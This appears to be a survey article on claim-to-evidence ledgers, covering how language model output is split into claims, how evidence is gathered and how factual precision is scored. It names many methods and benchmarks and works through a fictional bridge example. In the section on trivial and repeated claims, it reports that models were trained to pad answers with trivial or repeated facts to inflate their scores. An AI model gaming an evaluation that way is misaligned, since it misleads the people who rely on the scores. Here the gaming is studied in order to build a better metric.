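# Claim-to-evidence ledgers and the interventions they measure: checking and improving the factual accuracy of language models

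## Claims, evidence and ledgers

A claim-to-evidence ledger is a table for checking a text one statement at a time. Each row holds one claim from the text, the evidence found for it, and a verdict on whether that evidence supports it. Researchers mostly build these ledgers for the output of language models, which write fluently, but fluency is a poor guide to accuracy. Chen, Yu and Wang (2026) point out in *Evidence-Ledger Adjudication for Claim-Evidence Traceability* that the evidence cited for a fluent sentence may establish only part of it, or may contradict it.

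A claim is a statement that could be true or false and that someone could check against evidence. For example, "The bridge opened in 1931" is a claim, but an opinion such as "The bridge is beautiful" is not, and neither is a question. Evidence is anything that bears on the claim, such as a paragraph from an encyclopedia, a row in a database, or the record of what a model did while working as an agent, carrying out tasks with tools. *LEDGER* (2026) describes graphs that link an agent's claims to such records of its actions. All the evidence for one claim forms its evidence packet. The judge, who may be a person or another language model, reads the claim and its packet and gives the verdict.

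### A ledger for two sentences about a bridge

Suppose someone asks a model about the Ostrel Bridge, a fictional bridge, and receives this answer:

> The Ostrel Bridge opened in 1931 to a design by Marta Velling. It is the longest bridge in the region, and the county rebuilt it because of flood damage.

The two sentences contain four claims, and a ledger for them could look like this.

| Claim | Evidence packet | Verdict | Reason |
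| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Ostrel Bridge opened in 1931. | County register of public works: "Ostrel Bridge, open to traffic from 9 May 1931." | Supported | The register gives the same year. |
| Marta Velling designed the Ostrel Bridge. | County history: "Jonas Petrie designed the bridge alone. Marta Velling led the later rebuilding." | Contradicted | The history gives Petrie as the only designer. |
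| The Ostrel Bridge is the longest bridge in the region. | Road authority data sheet: length 412 metres. | Missing evidence | The packet holds no lengths for other bridges. |
| The county rebuilt the Ostrel Bridge because of flood damage. | Newspaper report: a flood cracked two piers and forced the rebuilding. Council minutes: the council voted to rebuild because the deck could not carry heavier lorries. | Mixed evidence | The two sources give different reasons. |

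These verdicts follow the definitions of Chen and colleagues. A claim is supported if the packet establishes it and contradicted if the packet conflicts with it. Missing evidence means that the packet does not establish the claim. Mixed evidence means that the packet backs one part of the claim and challenges another, or that its sources disagree, as the newspaper and the minutes do here. Chen and colleagues also give each row a field for the judge's confidence and a flag that marks the claim for the author's attention, both of which the bridge table omits.

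Telling a contradicted claim from one with missing evidence takes care. *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) gives the example "Shakira is Canadian". Wikipedia describes Shakira as a Colombian singer, which doesn't refute the claim, because a person can hold two citizenships. Annotators therefore had to choose the label "not enough info" unless they found something more explicit, such as a report that Canada had denied her citizenship. The designer row in the bridge ledger meets this standard only because of the word "alone". If the history merely named Petrie as the designer, Velling could have been a second one.

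*Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026) defines its labels differently. It counts a claim as refuted if the evidence contradicts it or if a thorough search of the collection finds nothing to substantiate it. It uses a single "uncertain" label for both incomplete and conflicting evidence. Under those rules, the claim about the longest bridge could move from missing evidence to refuted with no new information about bridges. Two ledgers can therefore give different counts of false claims for the same text, so readers need the definitions to interpret the totals.

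### Factuality, faithfulness and hallucination

Factuality is a claim's agreement with the world, while faithfulness is its agreement with a given source, whether or not the source is right. Huang (2026) illustrates the difference in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* with an example in which a passage gives the previous holder of an office and the question is who holds it now. A model that copies the name from the passage is faithful but factually wrong, while one that gives the new holder's name is right but unsupported by the passage. If the question were who held the office according to the document, the old name would be correct.

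The same ambiguity enters a ledger through its packets. If a packet contains only the old passage, the judge correctly marks the old name as supported. If it also contains this month's official list of office-holders, the judge correctly marks the same claim as contradicted. Whoever builds a ledger therefore has to decide beforehand whether it should measure faithfulness or factuality. A packet for measuring faithfulness contains only the given source, while one for measuring factuality has to include the best and newest sources that anyone can find.

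A claim can also be true but unfaithful to its source. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) give the example of a model that summarised a news article about a London mayoral election and correctly dated the election to 2016, although the article never mentioned the year. They call such a detail a factual hallucination and defend it because a good summary may draw on background knowledge. But when people checked one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles, more than 70% of the summaries contained something that the article did not support, and over 90% of the material from outside the article was wrong. Those rates are for models from 2020 and earlier and are weak evidence about current ones, but the distinction between faithfulness and factuality remains useful.

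Researchers have used "hallucination" both for output that is factually wrong and for output that is unfaithful to its source. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) calls these factuality hallucination and faithfulness hallucination. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace the word from machine translation, where it described output unrelated to the source sentence, through summarisation to its present broad use for fluent but factually wrong statements. They use an example to show why the distinction matters. A model receives a passage in which Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and a user asks where Holmes lives. The model replies that Holmes is a fictional character with no real address. A researcher who works on summaries might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the source, while one who works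 on general question answering might not.

To fix this, they require evaluators to state in advance which reference determines what is true, along with a conflict policy, a rule for which source takes precedence when sources disagree. A text then contains a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false by that standard, not merely of unknown truth.

As a working definition that covers both senses, a hallucination is a claim stated as fact that is false or has no basis in the source it should rest on. If the county history is right, the sentence about Velling is a hallucination. The ledger doesn't show whether "the longest bridge in the region" is one too. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, stress that models often produce such statements by guessing when they could have admitted uncertainty. A model can instead abstain, which means declining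 to answer or leaving out the doubtful claim.

### Fact-checking, attribution and truthfulness

The ledger's format comes mostly from datasets for automated fact-checking. FEVER, which Thorne and colleagues released in 2018, contains 185,445 claims. Annotators took statements from Wikipedia and altered many of them, for instance by negating them or substituting a different person. In a separate round, annotators who did not know the original sentence labelled each claim as supported, refuted or not enough info. For the first two labels, they also recorded the sentences that justified the choice. Some earlier work had rated claims on a multi-point scale of truthfulness. FEVER's three labels have since become standard, according to *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026).

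A table with no evidence column would hide the cases where a system reaches the correct verdict without the evidence for it. The best system that Thorne and colleagues built chose the right label for 50.91% of claims, but its score fell to 31.87% when supported and refuted labels counted only if the system also found the right sentences as evidence. The difference is nearly one claim in five.

*AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) used 4,568 claims that people had made in public, drawn from the work of 50 fact-checking organisations, instead of purpose-made claims. It added a fourth label for conflicting evidence and cherry-picking, which Chen and colleagues later merged into mixed evidence. Each claim comes with questions, sourced answers, a verdict and a written justification, which together amount to a ledger row. The annotation procedure also tested whether the evidence was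 enough for someone else to reach the same verdict. One annotator gathered the answers and proposed a verdict, and another, who saw only the claim and those answers, gave a new verdict. If the two disagreed, new annotators repeated the work, and if the disagreement persisted, the team dropped the claim.

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) starts from the text that models write and sets a standard for it called Attributable to Identified Sources. A statement *s* is attributable to a source passage *P* if an ordinary reader would affirm the sentence "According to *P*, *s*". For example, the statement that George Harrison was 25 years old when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out is attributable to a passage that puts his birth in February 1943 and the album in November 1968. The passage never gives his age, but the reader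 can work it out from the dates. A statement that misrepresents the passage is not attributable, even if it changes only a slight detail.

Rashkin and colleagues deliberately avoid judging whether *s* is true. They take the source as given and leave its quality to a separate measurement. A ledger that works this way shows whether the evidence consulted supports a claim, which doesn't establish that the claim is true. If the clerk who kept the county register wrote 1931 for 1932, the first row of the bridge ledger is supported but false. The claim about the longest bridge may be true even if the proof is in a data sheet that nobody opened. Packets also have limits when the search goes well. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues allowed their judge at most eight passages and 16,000 characters per claim.

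In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) proposed that society hold AI systems to standards of truthfulness, under which a system should make only true statements, or very nearly. They preferred this to a standard of honesty, which requires a system to state only what it believes, partly because outsiders can compare a statement with the world without first settling what it means for a machine to believe something. Training that rewards a falsehood could also produce a system that believes it, and that system could then state the falsehood without breaking an honesty standard.

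But nobody always knows what is true, so Evans and colleagues wanted to penalise only negligent falsehoods, which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system could feasibly have recognised as such. The claim about Velling looks negligent if a single web search would find the county history, and excusable if the only copy is on paper in an archive. Evaluating statements this way would help developers train systems, certifiers approve them before release and adjudicators settle complaints afterwards. Evans and colleagues concede that any mechanism for deciding what is true will make errors, and that political interests could capture the evaluators. A ledger removes neither danger, but it shows the evidence and the reason for each verdict, so an outsider can dispute a single row.

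### Four steps and two uses

Building a ledger takes four steps: split the text into claims, gather a packet of evidence for each claim, judge the claim against its packet, and score the text from the verdicts. *FACTS & EVIDENCE* (Boonsanong, Balachandran and colleagues, 2025) describes a working tool that does all four. A language model splits the text and rewrites each claim so that it makes sense on its own. A web search finds passages, and the model judges the claim against them and writes a short rationale. The tool tags each source by type, such as news or scientific article, and computes a credibility score from the share of the evidence that supports the claims. Users can exclude types of source they distrust, such as blogs, and see how the score changes.

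Mistakes can enter at any step, so a wrong verdict is not always the judge's error. Boonsanong and colleagues traced 30 of the tool's wrong predictions to their origin and found that 53.3% arose in gathering evidence, 26.7% in splitting the text and 20% in judging, though this is a small sample from one tool. The simplest score is factual precision, the share of a text's claims that are supported. In the bridge answer, one claim in four is supported, so its factual precision is 25%.

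Developers can use ledgers to measure the effect of an intervention, which is a deliberate change to a model, its training, its inputs or its output process intended to improve factual accuracy. Examples include access to a search engine, further training, or an instruction to abstain when unsure. Developers ask the model the same questions with and without the change, build a ledger for each set of answers and compare the scores.

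A ledger can also be part of the intervention. In Chen and colleagues' workflow, an AI agent fills in the ledger while an author is still drafting, and sends back every claim it hasn't marked as supported for revision, a further search or removal. On a test set of 2,335 claims, the agent sent back 1,270 of the 1,435 that needed attention and 295 of the 900 that did not. An author who received the bridge ledger would replace Velling with Petrie, look up the lengths of the region's other bridges, and either give both reasons for the rebuilding or find out which one the county acted on.

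## Splitting a text into claims that can be checked

The bridge ledger has four rows for an answer of two sentences. Turning sentences into rows takes four operations: choosing the sentences that contain something checkable, removing opinion and other uncheckable content from them, splitting what remains into small claims, and rewriting each claim so that it makes sense on its own. Researchers call the last operation decontextualization.

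Today a language model usually splits the text into claims by following a written prompt. The prompt in *MaxIM* (2026), a paper on training models to summarise, is typical. The model must write complete sentences that each express a single fact, use explicit nouns instead of pronouns such as "it", and include all the factual information in the text.

### The bridge answer, split well and badly

Suppose the answer about the Ostrel Bridge had a third sentence: "It is a beautiful sight, about 400 metres long." All three sentences stay because each contains something checkable, but "a beautiful sight" is removed. Splitting then gives five claims, and "it" becomes "the Ostrel Bridge" in each. "The region" and "the county" are harder to replace, because the answer never names them. If the user's question named them, the splitter can copy the names into the claims. If not, the splitter would have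 to guess, which would add something that the answer never stated.

A claim's verdict can change if the splitter drops a word or short phrase. The road authority's data sheet gives a length of 412 metres, which supports "about 400 metres long" but contradicts "400 metres long". Evidence is missing for the claim that the bridge is the longest in the region, but without "in the region" the claim covers every bridge in the world, and any list of long bridges contradicts it. Both errors would count against the model that wrote the answer, although the splitter made them.

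Losing "because" has the opposite effect. A careless splitter could turn the last claim into "The county rebuilt the Ostrel Bridge" and "A flood damaged the Ostrel Bridge". The packet supports both, but neither gives the reason for the rebuilding, and the dispute over that reason is why the row had a verdict of mixed evidence. The original two-sentence answer now yields five claims, three of them supported, so its factual precision rises from 25% to 60% although the answer is unchanged.

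Hu, Long and Wang (2024) collected errors like these in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, from cases in which a judge was right about a whole text but wrong once a model had split it. They found lost context (including lost causal and comparative links), vague references such as "this event", needless fragmentation, and changes of meaning. A change of meaning can hide a falsehood. *DecMetrics* (Huang, 2025) describes a text with a wrong birth date. If the splitter writes the correct date instead, the ledger will contain a supported claim that was not in the text.

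Such outright distortion seems rare with recent models. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports that two of its authors checked 410 claims from 15 responses by hand. One claim misstated the response, and 13 could not stand alone. But checking claims one at a time would not catch the missing "because", since each half of the split sentence matches the original.

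### From biographies to verifiable claims

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) did much to establish this way of scoring long answers in *FActScore*. They asked three systems for biographies of 183 people who had Wikipedia pages. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, split each biography into draft "atomic facts", short sentences that each convey one piece of information, and human annotators revised them. Other annotators then discarded the irrelevant facts and checked the rest against Wikipedia. The score is factual precision, the share of the checked facts that Wikipedia supports, with every fact weighted equally.

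They split text into units smaller than a sentence because sentences mix truth and error. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of those sentences combined supported and unsupported facts. A judge of whole sentences must either use a vague label such as "partly supported" or treat a sentence with one wrong date like a complete fabrication.

Biographies suit the method because, unlike much other writing, they consist mostly of specific, objective statements. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, objected that FActScore and SAFE, a later method that checks claims by web search, assume that every claim is verifiable. Their own metric, VeriScore, extracts only verifiable claims, so some sentences yield none. *VeriFastScore* (2025), which describes a faster version, defines a verifiable claim as one that describes a single event or state, with all the necessary modifiers,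 such as time and place, and that someone could check against a reliable source. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses VeriScore as its main measure, with GPT-5 as the underlying model.

Hu and colleagues compare FActScore and VeriScore on a paragraph about the Sukhoi Su-57, a Russian fighter aircraft. FActScore's prompt produces eight claims, including "One factor is its performance in combat situations", which nobody can check without knowing what it is a factor in. VeriScore's prompt produces five and drops the closing sentence about what the aircraft's success will depend on. Hu and colleagues count this as an omission, which seems harsh because a forecast that success will depend on "a variety of factors" gives a judge little to check.

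### Claimify

*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) presents Claimify, a splitter designed with particular attention to ambiguous sentences. It takes a question and its answer, splits the answer into sentences, and passes each one to a language model with some of its neighbours.

In the first stage, selection, the model returns the sentence unchanged, returns it without its unverifiable parts, or labels it "No verifiable claims", which ends the process for that sentence.

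The next step is disambiguation. Some ambiguity concerns reference. In "They will update the policy next year", a reader may not know who "they" are, which policy it is or which year. Other ambiguity is structural. A sentence might credit AI with advances in renewable energy and sustainable agriculture "at Company A and Company B", which could mean both advances at both companies or one at each. Most readers would settle on one at each if the context explained that Company A builds solar panels and Company B reduces farms' water use, but they could not if it only called both companies "environmental pioneers". If a group of readers would probably not agree on the reading, Claimify labels the sentence "Cannot be disambiguated" and drops all of it, including any clear parts. This happened to between 2.4% and 5.4% of sentences, depending on the model. As a result, even a plain falsehood never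 reaches the judge if it shares a sentence with a phrase that can't be disambiguated.

In the last stage, the model splits the clarified sentence into claims that make sense on their own. It puts anything it has inferred from the question or context in square brackets, so that readers of the ledger can see which words it added. For example, if a user asks about celebrities' views on the Middle East and the answer contains "John has called for peace", the claim becomes "John has called for peace [in the Middle East]".

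Metropolitansky and Larson compared Claimify with other methods on three properties. The simplest is entailment: if the source text is true, the claim must be true. Another is coverage, which they measure by breaking each sentence into elements and labeling each one as verifiable or unverifiable. For example, "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes" has two verifiable elements, the numbers, and one unverifiable element, "iconic". A splitter loses marks for missing a number or for extracting the claim that the flag is iconic.

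Metropolitansky and Larson measure context in a more original way, by testing whether adding a claim's missing context changes the verdict. A model writes a second version of the claim with as much context as possible, a search gathers evidence on each version, and a judge rules on both. Different verdicts usually mean that the splitter left out something important. Earlier evaluators had asked people whether a claim was understandable on its own, which can mislead in both directions. "John Smith supports government regulations" is understandable, but if Smith was speaking about electric vehicles, a search may turn up his opposition to regulating AI and make the claim look false. A claim that "the court" halted the Florida recount and helped secure Bush's presidency seems incomplete, but only one court fits.

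Agreement can also be accidental. For example, a page about a building designer named Miller might support the claim "Miller has been described as an architect", even though the original sentence was about Stephen Miller and immigration policy. The measure counts this as a failure because the evidence for the short claim does not support the full one.

GPT-4o split 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot into claims. The comparison included VeriScore, SAFE and DnD, a method that splits and decontextualizes in a single prompt.

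| Measure | Claimify | VeriScore | SAFE | DnD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claims that follow from the source | 99.0% | 99.2% | 96.6% | 89.1% |
| Verifiable elements captured | 87.6% | 56.1% | 87.4% | 92.2% |
| Unverifiable elements kept out | 88.8% | 96.9% | 26.2% | 19.5% |
| Claims that pass the context test (Google search) | 80.6% | 78.3% | 78.2% | 78.4% |

VeriScore excluded opinion but missed 44% of the checkable material, while SAFE and DnD extracted most of the checkable material and most of the opinion. Claimify did well at both capturing checkable material and excluding opinion. On the context test, it led by only about two percentage points, and its lead over VeriScore was not statistically significant when Bing was the search engine. About one in five of its claims still failed the test.

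When Metropolitansky and Larson removed stages of Claimify, they found that selection, which filters out opinion, contributed more than disambiguation. Without selection, a combined score for capturing verifiable elements and excluding the others fell from 83.7% to 54.4%. Without disambiguation, it fell to 75.9%, and the context measure did not change significantly. A language model did most of the grading, although the researchers agreed with 97% of its coverage labels in a sample of 80 sentences. They also acknowledge that Claimify may let through "The unemployment rate decreased in California" because it contains no ambiguous phrase, even though the verdict depends on the period.

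### Why the number of claims changes the score

There is no natural point at which to stop splitting a text into claims. Metropolitansky and Larson point out that a claim about plastic bag bans in California and New York can be split into one claim for each state, and that someone could then extract "California exists". People and models sometimes stop at different points. In *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), human annotators and ChatGPT produced different numbers of claims for 66 of 277 sentences, and ChatGPT produced more for 48 of those 66.

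Factual precision is a fraction, so each such choice changes it. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) uses the example "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments." If only the year is wrong, the sentence scores zero under VeriScore, which keeps it as one claim. Splitting it into separate facts gives credit for the correct parts, but the claim that France has 64.5 million people might then be checked against a figure for another year or one that includes the overseas departments.

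TriQua stores a core statement with its qualifiers attached. The search and the judge both use the whole statement, and the judge marks which component is wrong. TriQua separates the components only when scoring, so a sentence with one wrong component out of three scores two out of three. On 157 ChatGPT biographies, using the largest Qwen3.5 model, TriQua's scores differed from human scores by 8.2 percentage points on average, compared with 9.0 for VeriScore. The advantage is small, and the human scores count atomic facts, which favours a method with fine units.

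### Trivial and repeated claims

If every claim counts equally, stating the obvious can raise a text's precision. In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained one copy of Mistral 7B, a small open model, to write trivial facts about people and another to repeat easy ones. The ordinary model's biographies had a FActScore of 54.0%, compared with 83.0% for the trivial ones and 78.0% for the repetitive ones. Even GPT-2, a far weaker model from 2019, reached 82.2% after training on trivial text.

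Core, the proposed remedy, selects a subset of the claims after splitting and before judging. Each claim *i* has a weight *wᵢ* and a variable *xᵢ*, which is 1 if Core keeps the claim and 0 if it drops it. Core chooses the values of *xᵢ* that maximise the total weight, Σ *wᵢxᵢ*, under two conditions. No selected claim may entail another, and at least a fixed share of the selected claims must follow from the passages they came from. The second condition limits the damage from unsupported claims that splitting introduces.

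The weight measures how informative a claim is. The user, or a language model, first lists "bleached" claims that hold for almost any subject of that kind, such as "this person exists" for biographies. Another model then estimates how probable the claim *c* is given each bleached claim *h*, and the weight is

*w*(*c*) = min over *h* of [−log *P*(*c* | *h*)].

A claim that is nearly certain from the start has a weight close to zero. Core can subtract a small constant from every weight, which makes the weights of trivial claims negative, so the maximisation leaves them out.

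Suppose a padded answer about the Ostrel Bridge yields three claims: it opened in 1931, it opened in the twentieth century, and it has two ends. If their probabilities are 0.02, 0.6 and 0.99, their weights (with natural logarithms) are about 3.9, 0.5 and 0.01. The first claim entails the second, so Core keeps only the first, which has the larger weight. A constant of 0.05 removes the third. If the bridge opened in 1932, this selection lowers the answer's precision from two in three to zero.

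The same weights determine how finely Core splits a text. Core keeps a compound claim whole when its probability is lower than the product of its two parts' probabilities. This prevents a model from raising its score by listing every alternative. If a text states that a coin landed both heads and tails, the two separate claims would score 50%, but Core keeps the impossible compound claim and scores it zero.

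With Core, the scores for the trivial and repetitive Mistral biographies fell to 36.2% and 21.9%, while the score for the ordinary ones fell only from 54.0% to 49.6%. GPT-2's trivial text fell below 1%. The ordinary model's score fell further on medical questions, from 83.4% to 71.3%. By default, the weights also measure how surprising a claim is rather than how important it is, so the exact shade of the bridge's paint could outweigh the fact that the bridge is closed to traffic.

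### Fitting the size of claims to the judge

Splitting a text into small claims can help a weak judge but make a stronger one less accurate. On claims from Wikipedia, Hu and colleagues found that FActScore's splitting raised weak judge AlignScore's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on supported and on unsupported texts) from 54.8% to 56.9%. For MiniCheck, a stronger judge, balanced accuracy fell from 80.0% to 71.1%. *MiniCheck* (2024), the paper on that judge, had already reported that splitting brought no consistent gain and cost two to four times as much.

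Hu and colleagues explain the difference with a simple model of the gain from splitting:

gain = *A*(*k*_d)(1 − *E*) − *A*(*k*_o)(1 − *e*_r).

Here *A*(*k*) is the judge's accuracy on text of complexity *k*, with *k*_o for the original text and *k*_d for the pieces. *e*_r is the error from one search for evidence, and *E* is the combined error from splitting and from all the searches for the pieces. If *e*_r is 5% and *E* is 15%, splitting raises the overall accuracy of a weak judge, which classifies 60% of whole texts and 80% of pieces correctly, from 57% to 68%. For a strong judge, with 90% and 94% correct, overall accuracy falls from 85.5% to 79.9%, because simpler claims raise its accuracy by only 4 points while the added error is the same.

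Whether splitting helps also depends on the length of the text. Hu and colleagues built 3,000 passages of one to nine sentences and had GPT-4o split each into a fixed number of claims. For single sentences, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) fell steadily from 0.94 without splitting to 0.85 with nine claims. For nine-sentence passages, it rose from 0.62 to 0.73 at six claims, then fell back to 0.62 at nine.

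Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, found that each judge is most confident at a particular claim size. One small Llama 3 judge was most confident on claims with one piece of information, and a judge based on the older T5 model was most confident on claims with four. Their method, dynamic decomposition, trains a small network to decide at each step whether to split a claim in two or leave it. The network's reward is the rise in the judge's confidence, where confidence is the gap between the probabilities the judge gives to "true" and "false".

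Compared with fixed prompts, the judge's confidence rose by 0.07 on average. Accuracy rose by 0.12, but only on claims from the search service Perplexity. On ChatGPT's claims, confidence often rose when accuracy did not. In one setting with multi-sentence claims, the judge was slightly more confident than with FActScore's splitting, but its accuracy was 65% rather than 84%. Training a splitter to raise a judge's confidence is therefore risky.

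*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026) rewards correct verdicts and adds a checklist for the quality of the claims. Its splitter, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, first finds the verifiable part of a sentence and makes it self-contained. Before writing any claims, the splitter lists the relations they must preserve, such as cause, time and comparison, to avoid losing links like "because".

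Across six test settings, the judge's macro-F1 (the average of F1 scores on supported and unsupported texts) was 71.75% with this splitter, which produced an average of 8.14 claims per text. It was 69.76% with VeriScore's prompt (8.33 claims), 65.91% with dynamic decomposition (1.66) and 65.51% with FActScore's prompt (22.92). Dynamic decomposition hardly split the texts at all, and on long Copilot answers it led the judge to recognise only 8% of the unsupported ones. When Magomere and colleagues removed the checklist and the initial training on examples, the splitter also produced coarser claims, and on a dataset unlike its training data it did worse than the same model with no training.

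*The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) reports that splitting a text into smaller claims helped only when each claim came with its own evidence. Repeating the whole text's evidence for every claim did not help and sometimes made the verdicts worse.

The strong judges of 2026 further weaken the case for splitting claims to improve accuracy. Liu and colleagues tested TriQua on short claims with the evidence already supplied. The largest Qwen3.5 model reached an F1 score of 86.2% on unsplit claims, 85.9% with TriQua and 83.6% with VeriScore's splitting. Splitting made the judge too strict, since a whole claim failed if one piece was rejected. The test did not include searching for evidence, where narrower claims may help. But when the evidence for a short claim is already supplied, the main benefit of splitting is to show which part of a sentence failed,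 which is a reason to stop splitting before the pieces lose their qualifiers.

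## Gathering evidence and weighing its source

Once a text has been split into claims, whoever builds the ledger has to decide where to look for evidence. It could come from a document the user supplied, a fixed collection such as Wikipedia, or a search of the live web. These sources could lead to different results for the same claim. For example, the user's document could support the claim that the Ostrel Bridge opened in 1931, while Wikipedia doesn't mention it and an online newspaper archive contradicts it.

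### One document, one collection or the whole web

FACTS Grounding, a benchmark from Google, measures whether a response is faithful to a supplied document, rather than whether it is factual. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes its second version. Each prompt contains a document of up to 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words), a request such as a summary, and an instruction to use nothing else. Two judge models each label the whole response, and one ungrounded claim is enough to fail it. Because a model could otherwise score well by claiming almost nothing, the judges also disqualify evasive responses, such as a summary of the pros and cons of wind energy that mentions only that it is renewable and clean and has "some challenges too".

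A fixed collection gives everyone who uses the same copy the same evidence, but true claims that it doesn't cover are penalised. FActScore usually compares a biography with only a single Wikipedia page. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty that includes the true claim that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*. Flaherty's page doesn't support the claim, but the film's page does. When three people with full internet access checked 786 claims from biographies, FActScore's verdicts matched the majority verdict only 69.97% of the time.

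*FactAlign* (2024) replaced the Google search in SAFE, the web-based checker, with a search of Wikipedia. Its counts of supported and unsupported claims correlated with SAFE's at 0.93 and 0.82. These results make Wikipedia look like a better substitute for the web, but totals can correlate well even when the verdicts on individual claims differ. A search of Wikipedia can also find the film's page when a check against one page can't.

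The web covers more than any other source, but its contents and the search engine's ranking change, so the same ledger built twice may have different packets. The choice of source can also alter a comparison between systems. In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had gpt-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, write encyclopedia articles from memory on 1,000 of the most-edited topics in Wikipedia. They compared these articles with those in Grokipedia, a machine-written encyclopedia from the company xAI. Wikipedia supported 86.0% of the claims from gpt-5-mini and 79.1% of those from Grokipedia. A selection of other websites supported 76.3% and 73.4%. For the same articles, gpt-5-mini's lead was 6.9 points when checked against Wikipedia and 2.9 points when checked against the other websites.

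Model rankings also depend on which sources the models may use. Besides Grounding, Cheng and colleagues' leaderboard includes a test of short questions that models answer from memory, with answers confirmed in Wikipedia, and another test that allows web search. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the newer Gemini 3 Pro by five points with a supplied document but lost by 20 with web search. Claude 4.5 Opus scored 30.6% from memory and 73.2% with search, though the questions in the two tests differ. Anyone claiming that a model has become "more factual" therefore needs to specify which sources it could use.

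### SAFE's search loop and what replaced it

Wei, Yang and colleagues introduced SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator) in *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024). They tested it on LongFact, a set of questions that call for long, detailed answers on 38 topics.

SAFE first makes each claim self-contained and discards those that are irrelevant to the question. A model then searches repeatedly for evidence on each remaining claim. For the claim that Marta Velling designed the Ostrel Bridge, it might first search for "Ostrel Bridge designer". If the results mention Jonas Petrie, the next query can include his name. After a fixed number of searches, five by default, the model gives its verdict. *Confirmation bias* (2025) lists the labels as supported, irrelevant and unsupported, so a contradicted claim gets the same label as one for which the search found nothing.

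Zhao and colleagues ran SAFE on the 786 biography claims alongside FActScore and their own method, BAFE. BAFE checks a claim against one Wikipedia page and, if the page doesn't support it, runs a single Google search.

| Method | Evidence | Agreement with people | Cost per response | Minutes per response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FActScore | One Wikipedia page | 69.97% | $0.02 | 0.7 |
| SAFE | Five Google searches per claim | 84.48% | $0.49 | 28.7 |
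| BAFE | One Wikipedia page, then one Google search if needed | 89.31% | $0.07 | 7.2 |

BAFE beat SAFE with far fewer searches. Zhao and colleagues found that SAFE's five searches often returned the same results, and that Google's short extracts lacked context. But BAFE starts with Wikipedia, which gives it an advantage on biographies of people with Wikipedia pages, so its lead may not hold for other subjects.

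SAFE is now mainly a baseline for newer methods, which search less. FIRE stops searching once it can judge a claim, and VeriFastScore searches sentence by sentence. *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) trains a single model to manage the whole process. The model groups claims about the same person or event, searches only if it is unsure of at least one claim in the group, and writes a short memo of the results to reuse when checking later claims. SAFE made 107 searches per response on average, FIRE 38, VeriFastScore 16 and EAVer 3. On a human-labelled test set, EAVer's macro-F1 was 74.1%, compared with 62.1% for SAFE. EAVer still accepted 35.9% of the unsupported claims, compared with 65.6% for SAFE.

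In the same experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 reached a macro-F1 of 72.2% from memory, without any search, well ahead of SAFE. EAVer also relies on memory when it is confident about every claim in a group. This saves money, but it leaves the row's evidence packet empty, so a reader who doubts the verdict has nothing to inspect. A ledger that mixes these verdicts with search-based ones should at least mark the rows that rest on the judge's memory.

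Other recent checkers choose among several tools. The agent in *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation* (2026) has up to eight rounds. It is instructed to start with a web search, add a search of scholarly literature for claims about research, and preferably run code for claims that depend on a calculation. It returns a verdict and the level of the source. FaStFact, which *ElementCheck* (2026) describes, skips the search when the model is confident and otherwise reads longer passages from documents, because search extracts often contain too little information.

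### When the search misses the evidence

Boonsanong and colleagues found that their tool made more than half of its sampled errors while gathering evidence. They traced many of these to search engines that returned nothing relevant and to websites that blocked the tool or that it couldn't parse. The method for picking passages from the pages also mattered. On ChatGPT's answers, the tool's F1 score for finding errors was 0.46 when it matched keywords and 0.84 when it compared meanings using a good embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.

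Pavlíček and colleagues measured the effect of searching a larger collection. They checked 193 claims from FEVER and its successor FEVER 2.0, first against about 50 passages per dataset and then against 20.8 million passages from Wikipedia. For 128 of the claims, annotators had recorded the sentences that show whether the claim is true. One search put a complete set of those sentences into the packet for 127 of the 128 claims with the small collections, but for only 109 with all of Wikipedia.

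Accuracy fell by 19 points on FEVER and 17 on FEVER 2.0, and the loss came from the 65 claims that annotators had labelled "not enough information". The judge gave that verdict for 49 of them with the small collections, most of which held nothing on the subject, but for only 14 with all of Wikipedia, where it found pages about the right subject and ruled on the claims anyway. Some of those rulings may be correct, if the annotators overlooked a page, but they show that a larger collection can also produce unwarranted verdicts. The missing sentences were not the main cause of the loss, since the judge was correct on 101 of the 128 claims in both conditions, perhaps because other passages served equally well.

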